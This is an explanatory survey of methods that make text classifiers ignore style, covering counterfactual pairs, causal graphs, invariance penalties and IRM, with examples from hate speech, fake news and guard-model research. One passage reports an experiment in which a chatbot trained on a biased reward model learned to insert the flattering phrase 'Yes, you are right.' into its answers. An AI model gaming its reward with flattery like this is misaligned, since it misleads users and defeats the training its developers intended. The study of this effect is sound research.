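# Making text classifiers ignore style: counterfactual data augmentation, causal graphs, and the evidence on when they work

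## What it means for a classifier to depend on style

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of categories. Email providers use classifiers to catch spam, social media companies use them to find hateful posts, and chatbot companies use classifiers called guard models to screen users' messages and the chatbot's answers. The category should depend on what the text conveys, but often it also depends on the wording, so the program flags a coarse but harmless joke and misses a politely worded insult. Researchers have tried two broad remedies. One is to train on counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of a text that differ in a single chosen respect. The other is to draw a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what among content, style and label, and build the model to fit it.

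### Training, testing and scoring

Developers train a classifier on texts that people have labelled, for example as "hateful" or "not hateful". The classifier turns each text into numbers and computes a probability for each label. An algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the classifier's weights to make the label people chose more probable. The developers keep some labelled texts out of training and test the finished classifier on them.

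Suppose the test set has 1,000 comments, 100 of them harmful, and the results look like this (the counts are invented):

| | Classifier flags | Classifier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful comments | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless comments | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Precision is the share of flagged comments that are harmful, 80/125 = 0.64. Recall is the share of harmful comments that the classifier catches, 80/100 = 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71. The same calculation for the harmless class gives 0.96, and macro F1 is the average of the two, about 0.84. The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that the classifier flags, 45/900 = 5%. Accuracy here is 93.5%, only 3.5 points above what a program would reach by never flagging anything, though that program's macro F1 would be only 0.47.

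Label flip rate compares a classifier's decisions on several versions of one text. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) defines it as the share of original texts for which at least one paraphrase changes the decision. For example, if 200 texts have five paraphrases each, and at least one paraphrase changes the decision for 30 of the texts, the rate is 15%. The measure requires no correct labels, but a classifier that flags everything gets a perfect score of zero. In one of the paper's examples, a guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a score of 0.41, below the threshold of 0.5.

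Held-out texts from the training corpus share that corpus's quirks, so a good score on them may not carry over to other texts. An out-of-domain test uses texts from a source that contributed nothing to training, but a drop in score on such a test can have several causes. In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on OLID, a collection of English social media posts, and tested it on the English part of another collection, MLMA. Macro F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.431. Style may account for some of that drop, but the two collections also define "offensive" differently. OLID's labels emphasise direct insults and profanity, while MLMA's cover a good deal of indirect discrimination. In addition, only 11.8% of MLMA's English test posts are labelled inoffensive, so a modest number of errors can sharply lower the score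 for that class.

### Style, content and what travels with them

Content is the part of a text's meaning that is supposed to decide the label. Style is how the text expresses it, including tone, dialect, explicitness, a writer's habits, and register, the variety of language that suits an occasion, such as newswire prose or chat. The line between them is not always clear. In research on style transfer, where programs rewrite a text in another style, "style" often means whatever attribute a corpus has labels for, as *Text Style Transfer* (2024) explains, so sentiment counts as style along with politeness and formality. Yet turning a film review from negative to positive changes what it claims. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) reports no consensus on what style is, and sensibly concludes that an attribute that cannot change without loss of content is not a proper goal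 for style transfer. For a classifier, the task has to determine what counts as content. Sentiment is content if the task is to sort good reviews from bad, and in some tasks style itself is evidence of harm.

A correlation between style and label in the training data is spurious when it arises for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. *UNMASK* (2026) writes the statistical part of this definition as P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y), meaning that knowing a text has attribute a changes the probability of label y. This condition alone is too broad, because the word "excellent" in a favourable review would meet it. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) adds the condition that the dependence is not guaranteed to hold in general. In its example, a program predicts a diagnosis from doctors' notes collected at several hospitals. One hospital sees more cases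 of the disease and also uses its own boilerplate, so the boilerplate predicts the disease in these notes but not in notes from a new hospital. The hospital is a confounder, a common cause of the writing style and the frequency of the label. *UNMASK* also points out that a trained model may rely on only some of the correlations in its data, so finding one does not prove that the classifier uses it.

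Papers on style often mix it with topic, the identity group a text mentions, and the platform it came from. All of these vary together in real data. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (Zhao, Patwa and colleagues, 2025) charts hate speech across several platforms and finds that both the groups attacked and the manner of attack differ between platforms.

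Topic is the easiest thing to separate from style when parallel texts are available. In *Style or Content?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell two English Bible translations apart. Here style is the label and content is the distraction, the reverse of the usual problem. They used a parameter, α = 1 − I(C;S)/H(S), to control how many passages the translations shared. H(S) is the uncertainty about which translation a passage comes from, and I(C;S) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once one knows which passage it is. The translations share no passages at α = 0 and all of them at α = 1. A classifier trained at α = 0 scored 94.9% on an α = 0 test but 55.3% on an α = 1 test, where guessing gives 50%. It had mostly learned which passages went with which translation. A classifier trained at α = 1 scored 86.7% on the α = 1 test.

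A classifier can also depend on which identity group a text mentions, which is separate from style. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) describes an early toxicity model that gave high scores to harmless comments containing words such as "gay" and "transgender", whatever their tone. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, isolate the effect with 421 templates from HateCheck, a suite of short test sentences. They changed only the group named in each template, so style cannot explain differences in the results. Two of four large language models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about six other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One of the two, Hy4 Preview, did not flag "I really can't stand women like you." but flagged the identical sentence about trans people.

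Another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Much of this excess was a reaction to a way of speaking rather than to identity. On identical templates, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 points, and eight of the model's 13 false alarms were slurs that group members have reclaimed for their own use.

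Differences between platforms or sources can look almost exactly like differences in style. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) studies a detector of machine-written Russian and reports its AUROC, the probability that a random text from one class outscores a random text from the other (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Twenty-two style features reached 0.9973. The name of the source alone reached a median of 1.0000, because no source in the corpus supplied both human and machine texts. A high score for style features on such a corpus is therefore weak evidence that they would work on one platform where both kinds mix.

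### Explicit and implicit hate

Explicitness is the stylistic difference that gets the most attention in hate speech research. Explicit hate is direct and relies on recognisable words, as in "I hate those [slur]s". *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) defines implicit hate as coded or indirect language that disparages a protected group or person. One of its examples is "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white." The paper sorts implicit hate into six types: white grievance, incitement to violence, inferiority language, irony, stereotypes and misinformation, and threats or intimidation.

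Offensive words and hateful content can each occur without the other. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) sorts posts by both, so one of its categories is posts that contain slurs or profanity but abuse nobody. The annotation guidelines of *ParsHate* (2026), a Persian dataset, treat a tweet that calls a man an idiot as vulgar and offensive but not as hate speech. A classifier that relies on rude vocabulary will produce false positives on posts like these and false negatives on implicit hate.

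The way researchers collect data encourages this. Many older corpora began with searches for slurs and other offensive terms, and by ElSherief and colleagues' count, expletives appear in about 70% and 74% of the hateful posts in two of them. For their own corpus, they instead deleted every tweet containing a word from two lists of swear words and slurs before annotation, and ended up with 4,909 implicitly hateful tweets and 933 explicitly hateful ones. Statisticians call this selection, meaning that the choice of examples strengthens or weakens the association between style and label, regardless of how people write in general.

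Zhao and colleagues reduce style to a binary variable, explicit or implicit. This makes modelling easier, but explicitness depends partly on what a post says as well as how it says it. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) divides implicit hate by what a reader needs to recognise it: the surface meaning alone, the identity of a hidden target, or some missing context. Making a post of the third kind explicit means adding information that it did not contain.

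### A corpus in which register gives the label away

Reliance on style is hard to see clearly in hate speech classification because annotators disagree about what is hateful. It is easier to see in the classification of news articles as real or fake. The ISOT corpus, also known as "Fake and Real News" on the data-sharing site Kaggle, combines 21,417 genuine articles from the Reuters news agency with 23,481 from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Published classifiers routinely score above 0.98 on it, although deciding whether a claim is true normally takes evidence from outside the text. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) investigates what those scores reflect.

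Part of the answer was leakage. The corpus has a subject field whose values never overlap between the two classes, and a classifier given that field and no article text reached an F1 of 1.000. The agency's name appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. After a random split, 19.37% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set. Verma's logistic regression, which adds up one weight for each word or word pair, scored 0.9935 without the subject field. It still scored 0.9814 with the agency name and the duplicates removed as well.

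Verma then varied how the model represented the text, in nine configurations:

| What varies | Setting | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Word sequences | single words | 0.9801 |
| | single words and pairs (default) | 0.9814 |
| | singles, pairs and triples | 0.9820 |
| Vocabulary limit | 5,000 terms | 0.9835 |
| | 10,000 terms | 0.9823 |
| | 25,000 terms | 0.9817 |
| | none (175,406 terms) | 0.9800 |
| Weighting | repeated words count in full | 0.9773 |
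| | very common words stay in | 0.9828 |

Hardly anything changed the score much. Training on 543 articles was enough to reach 0.9334, and deleting the 1,000 words with the heaviest weights still left 0.9263. Verma concludes that "the shortcut is not a token; it is a register." The words with the heaviest weights fit that reading, since "said" and the names of weekdays point to real news, while "video", "featured image" and "getty images" point to fake news.

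The audit supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Words carry both subject matter and house style, and deleting the top thousand does not separate the two. A test on articles from subject categories absent from training has the same weakness, as Verma acknowledges, because it changes topic and publication together. In that test, the best linear model's F1 fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067, mostly because fake articles were rarer in the new test set. With their share held equal, it was 0.9427. DistilBERT, a small pretrained neural network, scored higher than the linear model on the ordinary test (0.9993) but much lower on the new categories (0.6886, again with equal shares). None of these models had learned to recognise falsehood, since on LIAR, a separate collection of short political statements, they ranked false statements above true ones only slightly better than chance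 (AUROC between 0.54 and 0.57).

*Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) provides firmer evidence that form can predict a label without topic. A logistic regression used 27 surface features, such as sentence length and the rates of punctuation and capital letters, none of which identifies the words in a text. It reached a macro F1 between 0.833 and 0.997 on benchmarks of human and machine writing.

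### Counterfactual pairs

Verma attributes the problem with the news corpus to its lack of articles from the same publisher that differ in truthfulness. Without them, a rule based on truth and one based on house style fit the training data equally well, and the classifier learns whichever is easier. Counterfactual pairs are meant to supply the missing comparisons.

The sentence "Women are too emotional to run a company" can be changed in two ways to train a sexism classifier. A label-preserving rewrite changes the style and keeps the sexism, as in "Put a woman in charge and the board had better stock up on tissues." A classifier can learn from this rewrite that bluntness is irrelevant to the label. A label-flipping edit reverses the label with as few changes as possible, as in "Women are not too emotional to run a company." A classifier can learn from this edit that the words "women" and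 "emotional" are not enough to determine the label.

Label-preserving and label-flipping changes can also be used to test a classifier. Feder and colleagues call the first kind of check an invariance test and the second a sensitivity test. An invariance test is the practical counterpart of counterfactual invariance, which means that a classifier's output would stay the same whatever the style had been. A classifier that flags everything passes this test, so it is not enough by itself. Scoring pairs can also add little to scoring each half separately. Wang and Song used 600 label-changing and 1,446 label-preserving pairs from HateCheck, and the share of pairs on which a model got both halves right was within 0.008 of the product of its accuracies on the two halves. The correlation between errors was more informative. For Hy4 Preview it reached 0.55 on label-preserving pairs, which link a plain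 statement to a respelled version of it, so when the model missed one version, it tended to miss the other.

A true counterfactual is the text that the same author would have written to convey the same thing in a different style. Strictly speaking, the tissues joke and all other rewrites are not true counterfactuals. In the hospital example, Feder and colleagues write the counterfactual as X(z), the note that would have resulted at hospital z with the diagnosis held fixed. Nobody can observe that note for a second hospital, because the doctor wrote only one note, at one hospital. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Every pair in a dataset therefore includes a text that somebody constructed to stand in for the unobserved one.

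Even careful people cannot always say what the reconstruction should be. Feder and colleagues point out that an editor moving a text from American to British English must change "colors" to "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether the locale affects what people write about or only how they spell it. The tissues joke adds a board, and perhaps some contempt, to the blunt version. The two refusals that the guard model scored so differently also differ slightly in meaning, because only the second implies that the user asked for something unsafe.

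Language models make rewriting easy, but they also make changes nobody requested. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o, when asked to change a text's sentiment, nearly always corrected its typos too. In one film review, the writer gives the film "a 2 instead of a 1" out of kindness; the rewrite calls the film "without a doubt the best" but keeps the rating of 2. To correct for such changes, *RATE* rewrites each text, rewrites the result, and compares the two rewrites, so that both texts have been through the same polishing. The comparison is unbiased if the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the tested model's score adds to that of the attribute under study.

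The one exception is text written by a language model, which picks each word using random numbers. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers which random numbers could have produced a given text, then runs an altered model with the same numbers, so the two texts differ only because of the alteration. No comparable procedure exists for human authors.

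## Causal graphs and the definition of counterfactual invariance

The predictions of a classifier that ignored style would show a particular statistical pattern even in ordinary data, which has no true counterfactuals because each post exists in only one version. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) derived this pattern in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* and found that it depends on how the texts and labels were produced. Two datasets can therefore contain the same numbers of toxic and harmless posts in each style but need different training methods.

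### How to read a causal graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. The arrows never form a cycle. Two variables with no arrow between them can still be associated in the data. In the hospital example, boilerplate and disease are associated because the hospital is their common cause, and the association disappears within a single hospital.

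Restricting the data by a common effect of two variables can instead create an association between them. Suppose swearing and toxicity are unrelated on a platform, and a researcher keeps only the posts that contain swearing, are toxic, or both. Every post without swearing in the collection is then toxic, so the absence of swearing predicts toxicity.

Statisticians combine these observations into a rule called d-separation. Holding a variable fixed blocks any path on which it is a common cause or a link in a chain, and opens any path on which it is a common effect. The rule determines from the graph alone which variables must be statistically independent.

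### The definition

Let X be the text, Y the label and Z the style, or whatever else should not influence the decision. With X(z) as the counterfactual text for style z, a classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) for all styles z and z',

except perhaps in cases that have probability zero. The condition applies to each text separately. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, compare it with a weaker one that concerns only overall distributions, and their counterexample is easy to carry over to moderation. Toss a hidden coin for each post, and flag polite posts on heads and swearing posts on tails. The classifier flags half of all posts whichever style people use, but a change of style would reverse the decision on every single one.

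Veitch and colleagues leave the choice of Z to the analyst, and invariance is sometimes the wrong goal. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of chatbot prompts that differ only in the race or gender mentioned. They labelled each pair by whether the difference matters for a correct answer, and trained the model to treat both prompts alike only when it does not.

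The next step is to divide the text into three parts. The parts are not particular words, and nobody needs to be able to name them, because only their causal relations to style and label define them:

- The style-free part, written X_Z^⊥, is everything in the text that style does not affect.
- The label-free part, X_Y^⊥, has no causal link to the label, though style may affect it.
- The mixed part, X_{Y∧Z}, has a causal link to both.

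Veitch and colleagues prove that a classifier is counterfactually invariant exactly when its output depends only on the style-free part of the text. They also prove that this part exists whenever Z has separate categories, such as polite and swearing. Training should therefore aim for a classifier that uses only the style-free part, but the dataset does not identify that part.

### The causal and the anti-causal graph

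*Domain Generalization* (Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues, 2022) surveys many methods that assume a simple causal graph in which content and style produce the input and only content determines the label. Researchers studying specific problems add nodes, such as a caregiver's writing style or the motivation and target of a hateful post. Veitch and colleagues instead focus on whether the text causes the label or the reverse.

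In the causal graph, the text affects the label. The example is a program that predicts how many shoppers will vote a product review "helpful". Shoppers read the review before they vote, so the style-free part and the mixed part both have arrows to the label. Sentiment is the Z that should not affect the prediction, yet changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes it.

In the anti-causal graph, the label affects the text. For example, a viewer decides how many stars a film deserves, then writes a review to explain the rating. A classifier has to predict the rating from the review. Here Z is the genre, and the classifier's prediction changes when we replace a comic actor's name with a romantic lead's.

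Both graphs also contain a dashed line between Z and Y, which represents associations that do not run through the text. These can come from confounding or selection. As an example of confounding, if books get more positive reviews than clothes, and people who buy books also mark more reviews as helpful, then product type links sentiment to helpfulness. For selection, suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies reach this number but only excellent horror films do. Genre then predicts the rating within the dataset. In both cases, the label-free part of the text reveals Z, and Z helps to predict Y, so ordinary training teaches the classifier to use that part of the text.

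An association is "purely spurious" if Y ⊥ X | X_Z^⊥, Z, where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". This means that once one knows the style-free part of the text, X_Z^⊥, and the style, Z, the rest of the text adds no information about the label, Y. The condition fails whenever style affects the label through the text. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which is therefore more helpful.

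### Two testable signatures

An invariant classifier uses only the style-free part of the text, so its output must have every independence that the graph implies for that part. Veitch and colleagues call these independences a signature, of which there are two.

| Graph | Why style and label go together | What an invariant classifier must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Confounding, selection or both | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |
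| Causal | Confounding only | f(X) ⊥ Z |
| Causal | Selection only, and purely spurious | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |

The marginal signature, f(X) ⊥ Z, means that polite posts and posts with swearing have the same distribution of scores overall. The conditional signature, f(X) ⊥ Z given Y, means that the two distributions match among toxic posts and also among harmless ones. When Z is a protected attribute such as race, fairness researchers call the first demographic parity and the second equalised odds.

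All three rows follow from the rules of d-separation. In the anti-causal graph, every open path from the style-free part to style goes through the label, so fixing the label blocks it. With causal data and a confounder, every path between the style-free part and style is already blocked because the label is a common effect on it, and fixing the label would open these paths. With causal data and selection, the path runs from the style-free part to the label, then to selection into the dataset, and back to style. Keeping only the selected posts opens this path, and fixing the label closes it. However, fixing the label would also open another path through the mixed part, so the last row requires the association to be purely spurious.

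The table doesn't cover causal data with both a confounder and selection, a case that matters in practice. In such data, fixing the label closes one path and opens another, so neither signature follows.

### A worked example

Suppose 80 of 100 posts with swearing are toxic, and 20 of 100 polite posts are. A perfect classifier flags exactly those 100 toxic posts. In both styles it flags every toxic post and no harmless ones, so it meets the conditional signature. But it fails the marginal signature, because it flags 80% of the posts with swearing and only 20% of the polite ones.

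Suppose both rates must be 50%. The classifier can then flag only 50 of the posts that swear, so it misses at least 30 of the 80 toxic ones. It must also flag 50 polite posts, of which at least 30 are harmless because only 20 polite posts are toxic. That makes at least 60 errors in 200 posts. No other shared rate gives fewer errors, because the minimum at a rate of r per cent is |80 − r| + |r − 20|, which equals 60 for every r from 20 to 80 and is larger elsewhere. The crude rule of flagging every post that swears would make only 40 errors.

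This case against the marginal signature assumes that the recorded labels are correct. Suppose instead that 50 posts in each group are really toxic, but annotators marked 30 harmless posts as toxic because of the swearing and missed 30 toxic posts because the wording was polite. The recorded counts are again 80 and 20. A classifier that judges every post correctly now flags 50% of each group, but scoring it against the recorded labels gives 60 errors.

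*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) analyses this situation as measurement error. Its example is predicting reoffending, where race affects whether the police report a crime but not whether somebody commits it. Under the paper's assumptions, a predictor of the recorded label is counterfactually fair exactly when it satisfies demographic parity. When the data are selected on the label, counterfactual fairness is instead equivalent to equalised odds. We cannot tell which case applies from the four counts in the example without knowing how the annotators worked.

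### From a signature to a penalty

To use a signature in training, Veitch and colleagues minimise the usual prediction loss plus a penalty weighted by λ. The penalty is a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. The estimate of its square uses two sets of scores and a kernel, a function that rates a pair of close scores near 1 and a pair of distant scores near 0. It equals the average kernel value over pairs within the first set, plus the average over pairs within the second, minus twice the average over pairs that cross the sets. The result is near zero if both sets come from the same distribution and positive if they do not. For yes-or-no decisions, the squared MMD is a constant times the squared difference between the two flag rates. In the example above, the perfect classifier's squared MMD would be proportional to (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.36 for the marginal comparison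 and zero for the conditional ones.

The marginal penalty compares the scores of the two styles over all texts. The conditional penalty makes the same comparison within each label and adds up the results. Both require a style label, or a proxy for one, on every training text. The main advantage of this approach is that neither penalty needs rewritten texts.

MMD is only one way to enforce independence. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) developed a similar approach at the same time and found that such penalties can make training more efficient even when the data contain no shortcut. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) introduced CIRCE, a penalty that encourages conditional independence, and tested it on benchmarks for counterfactual invariance.

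### Why a signature is not enough

A classifier can satisfy its signature perfectly and still react to style. The basic reason, according to Veitch and colleagues, is that a signature describes distributions, while invariance concerns individual texts. This can also happen if some styles never occur in the training data, or if the graph omits a common cause of style and text.

Fawkes and Evans show how wide the gap is. With two styles and two decisions, each post must belong to one of four types: the classifier would flag it in either style, in neither, only if it swears, or only if it is polite. Suppose the classifier flags 50% of posts in each style. The third and fourth types must then be equally common, but each may make up anything from none of the posts to half of them. A change of style might therefore alter no decisions at all or every one of them, and the observed rates would be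 identical. They prove in general that no set of independences puts any limit on how often a change of style alters the decision. (If the classifier flagged only 10% in each style, at most 20% of decisions could change, but that limit comes from the low rate and not from the independence.)

Their other main result is that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only invariant functions are those whose inputs style does not affect. If style affects every input, the function has to be a constant. This could be a problem for text, because a change of register can alter nearly every word of a post. The result does not necessarily rule out a useful invariant classifier, though, because "almost all" refers to models with randomly chosen probabilities, and the paper gives an exception. In that example, Z either adds 2 to a number or leaves it alone, and the outcome depends only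 on whether the number is even, so Z affects the number without affecting the outcome. Paraphrase is similar, since people can deliberately change their wording while keeping the meaning the same. How closely real language fits the exception is an open question.

Anthis and Veitch report equivalences where Fawkes and Evans find no guarantee. The results differ because the equivalences assume faithfulness, which means that separate causal effects do not cancel exactly. Under this assumption, any effect of style on a classifier would appear in the rates. Faithfulness is reasonable for many natural processes, but it is harder to defend for a classifier that an algorithm has adjusted until two distributions match, because exact cancellation is one way to make them match.

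A signature is therefore better as a screen than as a proof. *UNMASK* uses a similar check as a screen. For each suspected cue, it takes the training texts that contain the cue but don't have its usual label, and tests whether the classifier predicts that usual label more often for them than when the cue is absent. Only cues with a significant excess go on to the more resource-intensive test with counterfactual texts.

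Veitch and colleagues have data from only one environment, and data from more environments could narrow the gap. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that ordinary observations plus data from two auxiliary environments can be enough to determine counterfactuals if the environments satisfy a certain assumption.

### The experiments on reviews and sentence pairs

Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, with each penalty at many values of λ. In their first test, they added the spurious cue themselves. They took 100,000 Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, kept the first twenty tokens of each, and set Z by a simulated coin toss. Depending on Z, they attached "xxxxx" or "yyyyy" to some very common words such as "the". They then resampled the reviews so that Z matched the label (a high or low star rating) only 30% of the time. The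 data are anti-causal because reviewers write to explain their ratings.

When the cue is artificial, it is easy to make a true counterfactual by swapping the suffixes. The conditional penalty, which matches the graph, cut the share of predictions that changed after the swap to 1.4%. The marginal penalty got this share down to 2.8% at best, and strong marginal penalties severely damaged accuracy. So a penalty that doesn't match the graph can also produce some invariance, but partly by destroying information the classifier needs.

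The second test used sentiment in real reviews, with the star rating as a stand-in for Z. To imitate a change of sentiment, the researchers replaced adjectives from a list of positive words with random ones from a negative list, and vice versa. The label for the causal task was whether readers found the review helpful, and the label for the anti-causal task was whether the product was tagged "Clothing". In both tasks, the matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to the swaps. In the anti-causal task, the marginal penalty made the classifier more sensitive to them than it was with no penalty.

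To create an association between sentiment and the "helpful" label in the causal data, they required different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews to count as helpful. Sentiment thus directly shifted the recorded label, much as swearing did for the biased annotators in the worked example. The marginal penalty's success on this data fits the analysis by Anthis and Veitch.

The last dataset, MNLI, consists of pairs of sentences, labelled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The annotators received a label and wrote a sentence to fit, so the data are anti-causal. When they had to write a contradiction, they often used words like "not", and classifiers learn to rely on this. The researchers measured accuracy in the worst group instead of running a rewriting test, where a group is a combination of label and presence or absence of a negation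 word. The conditional penalty raised this accuracy considerably and lowered overall accuracy slightly, while the marginal penalty did not improve worst-group accuracy. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the classifier predicted the same label for every pair, which satisfies every signature, and its accuracy in the worst group fell to zero.

A later experiment on reward models seems at first to contradict the matching rule. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers as a human judge would, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) derived the marginal penalty from their causal graph but also tested the conditional penalty. They added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of answer pairs and to the rejected answer in the rest. A chatbot trained with an ordinary reward model used the phrase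 in all 50 sampled answers for 92.67% of test prompts. The marginal penalty reduced this share to 62.64%, and the conditional penalty reduced it to 19.78%.

The result makes sense given how the researchers made the data. They knew which answer was preferred before they decided where to put the phrase, so the label affected the text, and the conditional penalty is the right one for such data. The same paper also shows that the right penalty can reduce accuracy. In another experiment, the researchers filtered film reviews so that every positive one mentioned a particular concept, such as music. This is selection, which also calls for the conditional penalty, and that penalty did reduce the bias most. But with it, accuracy on reviews without the concept averaged about 61%, compared with 88% with the marginal penalty and 74% with no penalty.

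### What invariance guarantees on new data

Veitch and colleagues call two domains causally compatible if they share the same graph and the same overall frequency of each label, and differ only in the confounder's distribution or the selection rule. For instance, books might be rare in training and common in use. If the data are anti-causal, the invariant classifier with the lowest loss in the training domain also has the lowest loss of any invariant classifier in the new domain. For causal data, this result also requires that the association be purely spurious and that there be either no confounding or no selection. If there is confounding, the effects of the confounder and the style-free part on the label must also be additive. This condition would fail if the same joke counted as toxic on one forum and as friendly on another.

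The proof works because an invariant classifier can at best predict the label from the style-free part of the text, and under these conditions the relationship between that part and the label is the same in both domains.

On the Amazon reviews, the researchers raised the association between sentiment and label in the test data, starting from the training value of 0.3. Classifiers without a penalty quickly lost accuracy, and in the causal task they did worse than chance at 0.8. The matching penalty gave the best accuracy on the shifted data but slightly reduced accuracy on data like the training set.

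The conditions exclude many changes that moderators face. When Ren and colleagues moved a classifier from OLID to MLMA, both the share of inoffensive posts and the meaning of "offensive" changed, and either change alone voids the guarantee.

Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only comparisons among invariant classifiers, so a classifier that uses style may beat them all, including in its worst domain. In a counterexample adapted from Veitch and colleagues, a coded phrase occurs in exactly the posts that are both hateful and indirect. A classifier invariant to indirectness cannot use the phrase, because a direct version of the same post would not contain it. But on every platform, any post containing the phrase is hateful, so a classifier that uses it does better everywhere.

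The invariant classifier has the best worst-case performance if the association between style and label is purely spurious and both labels occur in every style. Any advantage from using style then depends on the direction of the association, and that direction is reversed in some compatible domain.

### Which graph fits harmful content?

In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) propose, as a practical rule, that if one of the two variables existed first and somebody produced the other from it, the first is the cause. The same task can therefore be causal or anti-causal, depending on how the data were collected. Classifying a text's intention is anti-causal if writers declared the intention before writing, but causal if other people read the finished text and annotated its intention. They also reviewed more than 100 published results on learning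 from unlabelled text and 30 on adapting models to new domains. The patterns fit their prediction that unlabelled text helps mainly with anti-causal tasks and that adaptation is easier with causal ones.

By this rule, most hate speech corpora are causal, because researchers collect existing posts and annotators then judge them. Posts that people or language models write in response to a request for a hateful or harmless post are anti-causal. Some training sets contain both kinds. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), which repeats the rule, notes that researchers often combine datasets without considering their causal direction.

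The case of found posts is less clear than the rule suggests. *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts* (Lyu and Jin, 2023) describes three ways in which a review and its rating can arise. The writer may rate first and then justify the rating, or arrive at a rating while describing the experience, or an annotator may read the review and infer what the writer felt. Hate speech annotation is close to the third, since a writer's contempt shapes the post and an annotator tries to infer the contempt from it. The more accurately annotators infer it, the more the data will behave as if the label had come first, which favours the conditional signature. The case for the marginal signature is stronger when annotators' judgements reflect more of their own reaction to swearing or dialect.

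A corpus collected by searching for slurs and later balanced by label has been selected on both style and label. If it also draws on several platforms with different habits and different amounts of hate, it has a confounder too. With this combination, neither signature follows. Veitch and colleagues mention another limitation, which is that their causal graph assumes no common cause of style and the style-free part. But platforms differ both in which groups users attack and in how they attack them, and in that situation the penalties discard more information than they need to.

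Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that no single independence constraint is right for every kind of shift. Where content differs between sources, they recommend comparing texts within each source. They also tested what happens when the constraint doesn't suit the shift, using images of handwritten digits in which both colour and rotation shifted. Ordinary training reached 25.2% accuracy, the marginal penalty 24.1% and the conditional penalty 32.2%. A method that chose a suitable constraint for each attribute reached 54.1%, which is not far above guessing because the label had only two values.

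*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) describes a way to find the right graph automatically. A model can satisfy the correct constraint and still predict well, whereas a wrong constraint forces it to discard useful information. The method therefore trains with three candidate constraints at once and gradually shifts weight to the one that is easiest to satisfy. It recovered the true structure on synthetic data and did well on image benchmarks. In moderation, however, if annotators in every source share the same prejudice against swearing, the method cannot detect it, because it judges predictions against the labels they recorded.

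### Invariance across environments

Behnam and Wang's method needs data from several environments, such as different hospitals or websites, and so does invariant risk minimization (IRM), an older and better-known technique. IRM looks for a representation of the text on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. Searching for this directly is too hard, so in practice developers use a penalty. They multiply the model's scores by a number w, set to 1, and compute how much the loss in each environment would change if w changed slightly. If a small change would reduce the loss in an environment, the model is not optimal there, and the penalty grows.

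IRM needs no style labels, only a record of which environment each text came from. Its goal differs from counterfactual invariance. Veitch and colleagues point out that one would not expect a judgement of a review's quality to be invariant to the website it came from. IRM also allows a classifier to rely on anything that is stable across the training environments, whether or not it is content. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) uses DistilBERT to study how IRM handles various shortcuts in text classification.

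*Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Madras and colleagues, 2020), an early study of toxic comments, shows what can go wrong. It used Civil Comments, a collection of about two million comments on news articles, some 450,000 of which are annotated with the groups they discuss. The spurious feature was whether a comment was about a particular group, which is topic rather than style, but the design would suit either. The researchers arranged the data so that this feature agreed with the toxicity label for 80% of comments in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. They trained a logistic regression, with and without IRM, on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning.

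| Group discussed | Accuracy on data like the training set: ordinary | IRM | Accuracy after the reversal: ordinary | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslims | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
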